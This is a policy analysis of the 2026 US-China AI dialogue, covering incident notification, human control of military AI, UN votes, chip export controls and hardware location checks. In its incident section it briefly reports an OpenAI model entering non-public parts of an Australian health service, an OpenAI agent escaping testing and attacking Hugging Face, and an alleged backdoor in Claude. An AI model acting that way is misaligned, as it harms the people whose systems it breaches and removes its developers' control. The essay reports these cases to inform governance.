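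This disagreement is almost entirely about words, and it would disappear if both governments wrote "all artificial intelligence" instead. Officials on both sides know what Trump means by "superintelligence", though the American name could mislead someone who knows only the research meaning, because a channel for "superintelligence incidents" sounds as if it excludes every system that exists today. The word both governments use, "incident", is likely to cause more trouble.

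### What counts as an incident

Neither announcement defines an incident, and most of the detail comes from Bessent. In September he referred to incidents related to national security. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in November he described a direct way for either government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. So governments would send the warnings, presumably after hearing from companies. Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, whether the side that receives a warning must answer, or how fast it must do so.

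Some cases from 2026 show how much this leaves open:

- In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal test. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The developer was American and the victim Australian, so it is unclear whether China should have heard about it.
- Another OpenAI agent escaped during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its chief executive told the UN Security Council that his team fought back with a Chinese open-weight model, because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked their requests. Warning China would have been one use of a channel, and asking China for help would have been another.
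- China could have wanted to raise the alleged backdoor in Claude. Bessent's description covers a government's warnings about its own models, so it is not clear that China could use the channel to ask about an American one.

The Standing Consultative Commission of the 1970s was clearer on the last point, since questioning the other side's conduct was its main purpose.

Christopher LaRoche, whose argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists EconoTimes summarises, thinks that the missing criteria could lead one country to mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert would help with this, but it also changes what silence means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country B finds an AI agent from country A inside its power grid and thinks there is a 70% chance that it got there by accident. A's government warns B promptly about 90% of real accidents. If A were attacking, it would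 send a false "accident" warning 30% of the time. If a warning arrives, the chance of an accident rises to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.63}{0.72} \approx 0.88$$

If no warning arrives, it falls to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.07}{0.28} = 0.25$$

Silence on an existing channel makes B think that it is probably under attack, whereas B would have thought an accident more likely than not if there had been no channel.

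B's inference is sound only if A's government learns about accidents in time. If it can warn B of only half of them, silence should leave B at about 63%. The danger is that B assumes A can warn it of 90% of accidents when the true share is 50%. Xiao calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap", because the companies understand what their models are doing and the governments have the power to act. She proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. For the channel to be safe, each side would also need a realistic idea of how long the other's government takes to learn of accidents from its own companies.

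### November in Shenzhen

On 10 November, before Trump's trip to the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that nobody should have illusions about their differences. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these topics.

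Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, so the restrictions were very close to what Xiao had asked governments not to do. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders held hands and hugged briefly, but that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

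Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said that American companies' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Bessent thus treated staying ahead as a safety measure, whereas Wang had defined fairness two months earlier as not seeking absolute advantage.

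It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The governments had announced no date for it by 17 November, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention a separate round. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

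### The Brookings and Tsinghua glossary

Unofficial groups had tried to fix the vocabulary problem before Geneva. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Xiao's institute at Tsinghua had been bringing experts together since about 2019 to discuss AI in national security. The experts met in neutral countries with private funding and no official delegations, an arrangement diplomats call a Track II dialogue. They concluded that they needed a glossary so each side would know precisely what the other meant.

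Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that the US and Chinese teams discussed six terms at their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024. The terms were weapons system, unmanned system, autonomous weapons system, lethality, human-machine interaction, and "autonomy and automation". The teams compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published and did not try to write shared ones.

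This method leaves any disagreement between the governments unresolved, and Brookings did not say which of the six terms were disputed. The comparison could still be useful. If the two governments had published their positions on "heavy" missiles side by side in 1972, the Soviets would still have built the SS-19, but it would have surprised fewer Americans.

Brookings hoped that its work and the official talks would inform each other, but did not report that any official had adopted the glossary. The first six terms come from the military, whereas the 2026 dialogue is mostly about the most capable commercial models. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, expected the first meeting to settle basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The September announcements contain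 no definitions. The Center for American Progress wanted the governments to define "genuine security threat", starting narrowly. It noted that even "loss of control" has many meanings in Chinese, so the present talks could use a glossary.

### Arguments against talking, and the replies

Bessent gave the most common American objection to a pause on 8 September, while preparing for the New York round. "We can't pause," he said, because "the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress replied that he was assuming China's answer without asking. It also argued that the two sides need shared interests rather than trust. The Communist Party fears anything that could threaten its rule, and it probably worries more about a reckless American lab than about its own companies.

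That is a good reason for China to attend, but it does not fully answer Bessent. A government that fears American laboratories will want them to slow down, which is what the sceptics in Washington suspect China of wanting. The argument is much stronger for sharing information about accidents than for an agreement to slow both countries down.

American supporters of talks disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities, while the United States tightens its export controls. A Chinese sceptic could cite this position as proof that safety talks are a way to hold China back. Triolo wants the governments to agree on red lines in areas such as cyber operations and model theft.

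MacCarthy and Schonander think even Triolo's plan is too much for now. They want regular meetings at which specialists share methods for testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel." Each government acts for its own reasons, so neither has to trust the other to keep a bargain. The drawback is that neither government does anything it would not have done anyway, though one might adopt a better test because it had learned that the test existed.

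Chinese doubts are partly about the format. Cai objected to letting a few technological powers run AI governance as a closed club. After the September announcement, a reporter asked Guo whether a two-country dialogue was closer to the American model than to China's. Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the "main channel", but called the dialogue "an inherent element" of building strategic stability with the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In July, China had started an AI cooperation organisation with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China can therefore talk to Washington and still claim to speak for poorer countries.

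The best reply to both sets of sceptics is that accidents will happen whether relations between the two governments are good or bad. In May, Xiao called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow work such as comparing safety tests and rehearsing incident responses. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests first sharing non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even that.

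The Center for American Progress went a little further by proposing that American officials brief the Chinese on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. This would be a stronger signal than another assurance, because the Americans would be giving a rival an embarrassing account of how an American company lost control of a model. The briefing would also require the company's cooperation.

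## "Human control" of military AI in Lima and Shenzhen

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting contains the most specific promise about military AI attributed to Trump and Xi, but neither government has put it in a published text. Biden and Xi did publish a promise in Lima in November 2024, but it covers only nuclear weapons. Xi also has his own formula, that AI must always remain under human control. These three statements concern different things but could easily be confused.

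### Three statements that sound alike

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). On the rest of military AI, they stressed only the need to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner", a standard any defence ministry could claim to meet. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considered that statement the one notable new point in an American readout that otherwise resembled the previous year's.

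Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) reports that the Chinese government's summary echoed the nuclear point. Chinese state television was still repeating both Lima sentences two years later, in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). So both governments appear to stand behind the Lima promise.

Shenzhen differed from Lima. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026, in remarks that AsiaOne published, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later said that no major operation should start without human involvement.

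These rules differ. Requiring human involvement in every decision covers small actions as well as large ones, but an analyst who glances at a screen is arguably involved. A ban on autonomy is stricter, but Bessent applied it only to major actions. A rule about starting operations would let a commander order an attack and then leave drones to choose their own targets. Bessent was speaking off the cuff on television, and he runs the Treasury rather than the Pentagon, so it would be a mistake to rely heavily on his exact words, though the public has no others.

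Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, but it contains no military pledge. Xinhua's fuller Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), reports that Trump named "super intelligence" as a field for more cooperation. It does not mention military decisions either.

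China's omission is not a denial. Xi may have agreed in conversation to something his officials did not want in writing, or Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as an agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Xi's formula has not appeared in a joint text either. He used it at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), but Xinhua did not include it among the eight understandings it listed two days later. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

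| | Lima, 2024 | Bessent on Shenzhen, 2026 | Xi's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind it publicly | Both governments | The US Treasury secretary | China |
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, with a ban on autonomy in "major" actions | All AI |
| A clear breach | Software that can order a nuclear launch | Software that starts a large attack by itself | A commercial model that escapes its developer |

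### What the human might actually do

Control over a weapon can mean at least four things in practice, and they differ most when an enemy jams the radio link between the weapon and its operator.

| Kind of control | The human's part | If the enemy cuts the link |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An officer confirms each target before the weapon fires | The weapon cannot fire |
| Supervision | The weapon picks targets and an officer can stop it | The officer can no longer stop it |
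| Rules in advance | An officer sets the area, the hours and the types of target, then launches | Nothing changes |
| Shutdown | Someone can switch the system off | Nobody can, unless engineers built it to stop by itself |

Armed forces have a reason to prefer looser kinds of human control, since a drone that needs permission for every shot cannot fire once its link fails. Supervision is already normal in missile defence, because a warship may have only seconds to hit an incoming missile. Setting the rules in advance is an even older practice, used in sea mines.

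The Lima sentence comes closest to approval, since it concerns a single decision by a national leader. Bessent's wording could fit any of the four. Xi's formula is mostly about whether people can still direct and stop AI systems at all. In that sense, a drone that searches for targets by itself but follows its instructions is under human control, while an unarmed chatbot that copies itself out of a laboratory is not.

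Even human approval can be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. CCTV News retells a CNN report from September 2026 about an American patrol on the high seas that prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report had wrongly identified it as carrying nuclear material. At the last moment, an officer reviewed the intelligence report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. Boarding the ship would not have broken any version of Bessent's rule, because humans would have made the decision, even though AI had informed it.

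CCTV News follows this story with Defence Secretary Hegseth's order in early 2026 to move American forces towards an "AI-first" way of fighting. A Chinese viewer could reasonably see the American interest in human involvement as a slogan.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

In April 2018 China told UN talks on conventional weapons in Geneva that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its position paper for those talks gave such weapons five characteristics:

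- lethality, meaning enough explosive or other means to kill;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the whole task;
- no way for anyone to stop the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

On the natural reading, the ban covers only weapons that have all five characteristics. Hardly any weapon does, and hardly any army would want one that did, so China would give up almost nothing. The proposal also covered only use, which left China free to develop the technology.

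The US Defense Department defines the category much more broadly. Under its directive on autonomy in weapons, last updated in January 2023, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires senior officials to review some systems.

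The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, is autonomous under the American definition but not the Chinese one. It circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives into any radar it finds, without human approval. The Chinese definition excludes it because it attacks only radars and does not learn. Both governments could therefore promise to keep autonomous weapons under human control, keep the Harpy or a similar weapon, and disagree about whether the promise applied to it.

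China's 2022 proposal was more useful because it separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states should prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The unacceptable category closely resembles the 2018 definition, so most weapons armies want would still fall in the acceptable category, for which nobody has written the rules.

The United States took a different route in February 2023 with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of good practices. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China has not. Endorsing states agree, among other things, to train the people who use military AI and to keep the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but they do not promise that a human will approve each strike.

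The first version of the declaration also called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Americans dropped that sentence from the final version in November 2023. A conference in Seoul included it in a separate document in September 2024, which about 60 governments endorsed but China declined to endorse. Two months later, Xi accepted the shorter sentence in Lima.

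Software that sorts satellite data and is used to warn a president of incoming missiles informs the decision, so the Seoul text covers it and the Lima text, which lacks the missing words, does not. That may be why China accepted the Lima text and refused the Seoul one. Or it may simply have preferred a deal with Washington to joining a document that American allies had helped write.

### The votes at the United Nations

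The UN General Assembly's resolution of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), went further than Lima. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) quotes it as demanding human control and oversight over nuclear "command, control and communications systems", which covers the computers and radio links as well as the final order.

The Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States voted against it, along with Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China did not vote against it, but the UN's account lists only the opponents, so China may have voted in favour or abstained.

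The American vote seems inconsistent with the US position in Lima, and even more so with the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. That promise is about as broad as the resolution. The most likely explanation is that Washington objected less to the practice than to having the Assembly, where most members have no nuclear weapons, prescribe it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, from the Arms Control Association, supports this explanation. Both countries also opposed a general resolution on military AI, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* likewise concludes that great-power rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what the nuclear resolution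 can do.

An American official could add that the resolution is not binding and that most of its supporters have no nuclear forces to change. Still, a Chinese diplomat can now accurately say that the United States voted against human control of nuclear weapons systems and China did not. The votes are little evidence of which country's systems are safer. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session, so the two countries will argue about it again.

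The American position on conventional weapons is similar. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that in November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, in favor of states completing the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. A year later, in the week of Bessent's interview, governments at UN talks committed to developing regulations by 2028, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the result and left open whether the rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

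### Could either side detect a breach?

A missile looks the same on radar whether a president or a computer ordered the launch. In the 1970s each superpower could watch the other test multiple warheads, but the difference between a drone that needs human permission to strike and one that does not may be a software setting, which a technician can change in minutes and change back before an inspection.

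In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a nuclear command system called Perimeter, designed to allow retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. In the usual account, the leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. The public learned of it only in the 1990s, partly through Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer. People could still argue about whether Perimeter kept humans in control, since the leaders set the rules in advance and the officers would make the final choice.

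A rival can learn more on the battlefield. If drones keep finding new targets after the rival jams their link, nobody is approving each shot. The speed of an attack is also a clue. In a made-up example, a swarm attacks 600 targets in five minutes. With 50 officers approving targets, each target gets 25 seconds of one officer's attention. With ten officers, it gets five seconds. The rival can count the targets and the minutes only after the attack, and it still has to guess the number of officers, so the same attack might look like careful approval or like none.

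### Is a vague pledge better than none?

According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Sullivan said that neither country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, and called the Lima principle "a good place to start".

The best argument for the sentence is that it needs little enforcement. Leaders want to keep the power to start a nuclear war in their own hands whatever their rival does, so neither side needs to catch the other cheating. A published promise may still help domestically, because an officer who opposes automating a launch procedure can point to it.

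This argument is much weaker for drones and ships. Each side gains by giving those weapons more autonomy, and gains most if the other holds back. A promise about these weapons would have to restrain a side that wanted to break it, and Bessent's version does not define a "major" action.

The case against vague pledges is that they make a danger look settled. Suppose that warning software raises ten false alarms over some period, and that an officer who checks each one independently is fooled once in a hundred times. The expected number of mistakes is 0.1. Now suppose that one time in ten the officer skips the check and trusts the machine. The expected number becomes

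$$10 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) = 1.09$$

The risk is about eleven times higher in one arrangement than in the other, although both have the same human in the same position and both satisfy the Lima sentence. A government that treated the sentence as sufficient would have no reason to find out which kind of officer it had.

This seems a reason to add to the Lima promise rather than regret it, since neither government appears to have relaxed anything because of it. Shenzhen is more worrying because Americans may come to believe that China accepted a limit that appears in no Chinese text, as some believed the Soviet Union had done on heavy missiles after 1972. The next Chinese drone exercise would then look like a broken promise, while Chinese officials could truthfully answer that they had never published such a promise.

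The two governments could define human control in either of two planned documents. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and in September their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum might help even without a definition. If the merchant ship in the CNN story had been Chinese, an American commander could have asked Beijing about the cargo before sending a boarding party.

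## Chip export controls and location checks

Outsiders cannot easily check a promise to keep humans in charge of software, but advanced AI also needs physical chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has barred companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China. American officials say the ban protects an American lead that keeps the world safer, while Chinese officials call it containment. Many American lawmakers now also want exported chips to report their location. Researchers have proposed similar technology so that rival countries could check each other's conduct, but Chinese regulators have treated such technology as a possible backdoor.

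### Two views of an American lead

In September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The reason was partly military, since a chip that trains a chatbot can also train software that picks targets. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, still argues this way, and supported "denying our adversaries access to compute power" in a statement on Capitol Releases.

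The stability argument is that slowing the follower gives the leader time to be careful. If testing a new model properly takes six months, a country with a one-year lead can run the tests and stay ahead, but a country with a one-month lead cannot. However, nothing makes the leader use the time for testing. Asia Times (2026) reports that Trump said in July 2026 that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", which does not suggest a plan to slow down.

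That month, the Chinese newspaper Global Times argued that Washington no longer expected to knock China out in one blow and was trying to make its window of advantage last as long as possible, a description Sullivan might have accepted. The two governments mostly agree about what the controls are for but disagree about whether a long American lead would be safe for China, so their conflict is over interests more than words.

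Chinese commentators also say that the controls push Chinese companies to build their own chips, and that the controls show what Washington wants from AI talks. Chen Xia, a columnist based in Shandong, predicted before the September summit that the talks would produce "toothless" clauses on risk because the United States would not compromise on chips.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. This is a reason to take the Chinese view seriously, because if they are right, the controls could help create the determined rival that the policy is supposed to hold back. The American case is much stronger if China would race anyway, since that risk disappears.

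### From the H20 to the H200

The United States has changed its rules on which AI chips can be sold to China several times. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export limits, but the Trump administration halted sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher (2025) describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. A rule of January 2026 then let the Commerce Department consider sales of the much more powerful H200 case by case.

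By 11 May 2026 the department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. These figures come from a House committee report summarised in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. Those approvals are hard to reconcile with the aim of denying military uses, although the department said it imposed extra security requirements.

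Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, but that there was a "paucity of orders". According to AsiaOne, he attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". But Beijing also controls who may buy, and in January it allowed three of its largest technology companies to order H200s, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Weak orders may therefore reflect government policy more than weak demand. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

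### The restrictions of 16 November

Until November, Chinese companies could legally get around the ban by renting time on Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, because the controls covered shipments but not remote use. On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, announced that it was closing this gap.

Under the new rule, a data centre needs a licence if it uses advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

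Neither government publicly treated the date as a message. The BIS (2026) announcement does not mention the summit and gives only a technical reason, that remote computing should not let anyone get around existing restrictions. Trump, who left for Asia on the day of the announcement, said "we're having a very good relationship with China right now". He suggested that the Commerce Department had held back an earlier restriction to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

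China's commerce ministry said that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and contrary to the two sides' understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Neither used the phrase "constructive strategic stability", but their complaints about broken agreements were close to the use that its American critics had predicted in May.

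A scandal at home probably explains the timing of the announcement better than a wish to put pressure on Xi. The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had then publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against Megaspeed. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) includes comments from Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who said that officials in Beijing also blamed divisions inside the administration, and that this gave them a reason to stay close to Trump. The article also describes the rare airport welcome that Xi gave Trump two days after the announcement.

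Who wrote the rule may matter more for the AI dialogue than the rule's date. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. Chinese negotiators are therefore discussing AI safety with Bessent, whose department helped write the latest chip restrictions.

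### Do the controls slow China?

The American claim that the controls slow China and the Chinese claim that they speed up self-reliance can both be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without controls China would add 100 units of computing power this year and 30% more in each later year. With controls it adds only 30 units, from its own factories, but it invests so heavily that the figure grows by 60% a year. China then adds less each year than it would have without controls until

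$$n = \frac{\ln(100/30)}{\ln(1.6/1.3)} \approx 5.8 \text{ years}$$

After that it adds more. If Chinese output grew by only 45% a year, the crossover would take 11 years. Someone who expects the decisive period in AI within three years could therefore support the controls, while someone who expects it in fifteen could oppose them, even if they agreed on every figure.

The evidence on chip export controls is mixed. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in 2026. Asia Times lists several ways Chinese companies have coped, including using smuggled chips, renting data centres in Southeast Asia, allegedly copying from American models, and adopting efficiency techniques such as mixture of experts, which activates only the part of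 a model that each query needs.

If smuggled and rented chips account for most of China's progress, chips matter a great deal and the controls have gaps. If better methods account for it, even controls without gaps would achieve less than their supporters hope. The November rule may help show which explanation is right, because a sharp slowdown in Chinese progress after the loss of rented chips would suggest that those chips had been important. The result will still be hard to interpret, since companies can find new suppliers and new methods at the same time.

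China keeps asking Washington to loosen the controls, which suggests it thinks they do some harm. But it probably doesn't find them crippling, since it also limits how many H200s its companies buy. Both policies make sense if Beijing wants the chips now but fears depending on them later.

### How a chip can show where it is

Chips can be smuggled because exporters usually lose track of them after they leave the warehouse. The simplest remedy is to send someone to the data centre to count the chips. The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject, would allow such visits, as well as written statements from companies and electronic signals called pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

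A ping check needs a secret key that the manufacturer stores inside the chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers after time $t$ can be no further away than

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, so an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer but cannot speed it up, which means that a chip can look further away than it is but never closer.

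The check has gaps. A smuggler who extracts the key can put it in a cheap device near the server. A slow network can make an honest customer look suspicious, and a chip that never goes online cannot be checked. The check also does not identify the user, so a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia would pass it. This is why the November rule covers customers as well as places.

Location is the least intrusive thing a chip could report. With more elaborate hardware, a chip could also record the computations it runs, or stop working unless it regularly receives signed permission. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a separate security processor to each AI chip that would let the chip's owner prove what the chip has done and commit to what it will do. The processor would sit inside a casing that disables the device if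 anyone tampers with it.

Chip-based checks are attractive for arms control because an outsider cannot tell by looking at a data centre whether it is running a shopping site or training an AI model in breach of a treaty. If two countries agreed to run certain safety tests before any very large training run, the chips could supply evidence that both had done so, without either side handing over its models.

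### Why China summoned Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20 and provide supporting documents. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American experts considered location tracking and remote shutdown technically mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. Its chief security officer wrote a few days later that backdoors would be a gift to hackers.

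The regulator published no evidence that the H20 contained such a function, and the bill it alluded to was not law, so its accusation about the H20 was weak. Its worry about later chips was reasonable, though, because Congress was openly discussing requiring American companies to build in something similar.

Beijing may have had motives besides fear of sabotage. Two weeks before the summons, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the United States was selling China its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, which also helped Chinese chipmakers. Beijing would have acted in much the same way whether it feared sabotage or wanted an excuse to favour its own industry, and it probably had both motives.

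Supporters of location checks think the fear is misplaced. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, argues that ping checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. This seems right about the ping itself, which reveals little more than a rough distance. But a Chinese buyer would have to take the manufacturer's word that the chip does nothing else, and American law could change what the manufacturer has to build. Aarne and Petrie share the underlying worry, warning that one bloc could hide flaws in a permission system and use them to restrict the other bloc's chips.

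### The bills in Congress

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would require location checks on covered chips within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense departments would then have a year to study further measures, including "workload verification", which checks what a chip is computing. The government could later make some of these measures compulsory. A Chinese regulator reading that timetable would expect a modest location check to be only the first step, like McNamara's thin missile shield.

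Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" that month. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could do it.

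In July 2026 Senate leaders planned to add the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, according to Senator Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). China denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The Megaspeed affair then gave the bills fresh momentum, and on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one the sponsors needed. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

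| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block other advanced sales |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American rules |

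Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on 30 November that specialist cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Chinese officials can fairly say that part of what they warned about in 2025 is now a condition of doing business with Nvidia, although the software is not a secret backdoor, because customers know about it.

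### A design that both sides could accept

Publishing the design would be a start, because Chinese experts could then examine it line by line. Engineers already develop some security chips, such as OpenTitan, in the open. But experts can miss a deliberately planted weakness. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two published encryption standards. They consider several measures beyond publication.

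| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review an existing design | Experts from several countries inspect a commercial security chip | Manufacturers rush such chips to market and build them for lower stakes |
| Design a new one together | Each side has to justify every choice to the other | The rivals must cooperate closely on sensitive hardware |
| Use two processors | Each bloc makes one, and the device locks if their outputs differ | Extra cost, and both sides must still trust the casing around them |
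| Build each other's casing | Each bloc makes the tamper-proof shell for the other's chips | Not suitable for the processor itself |

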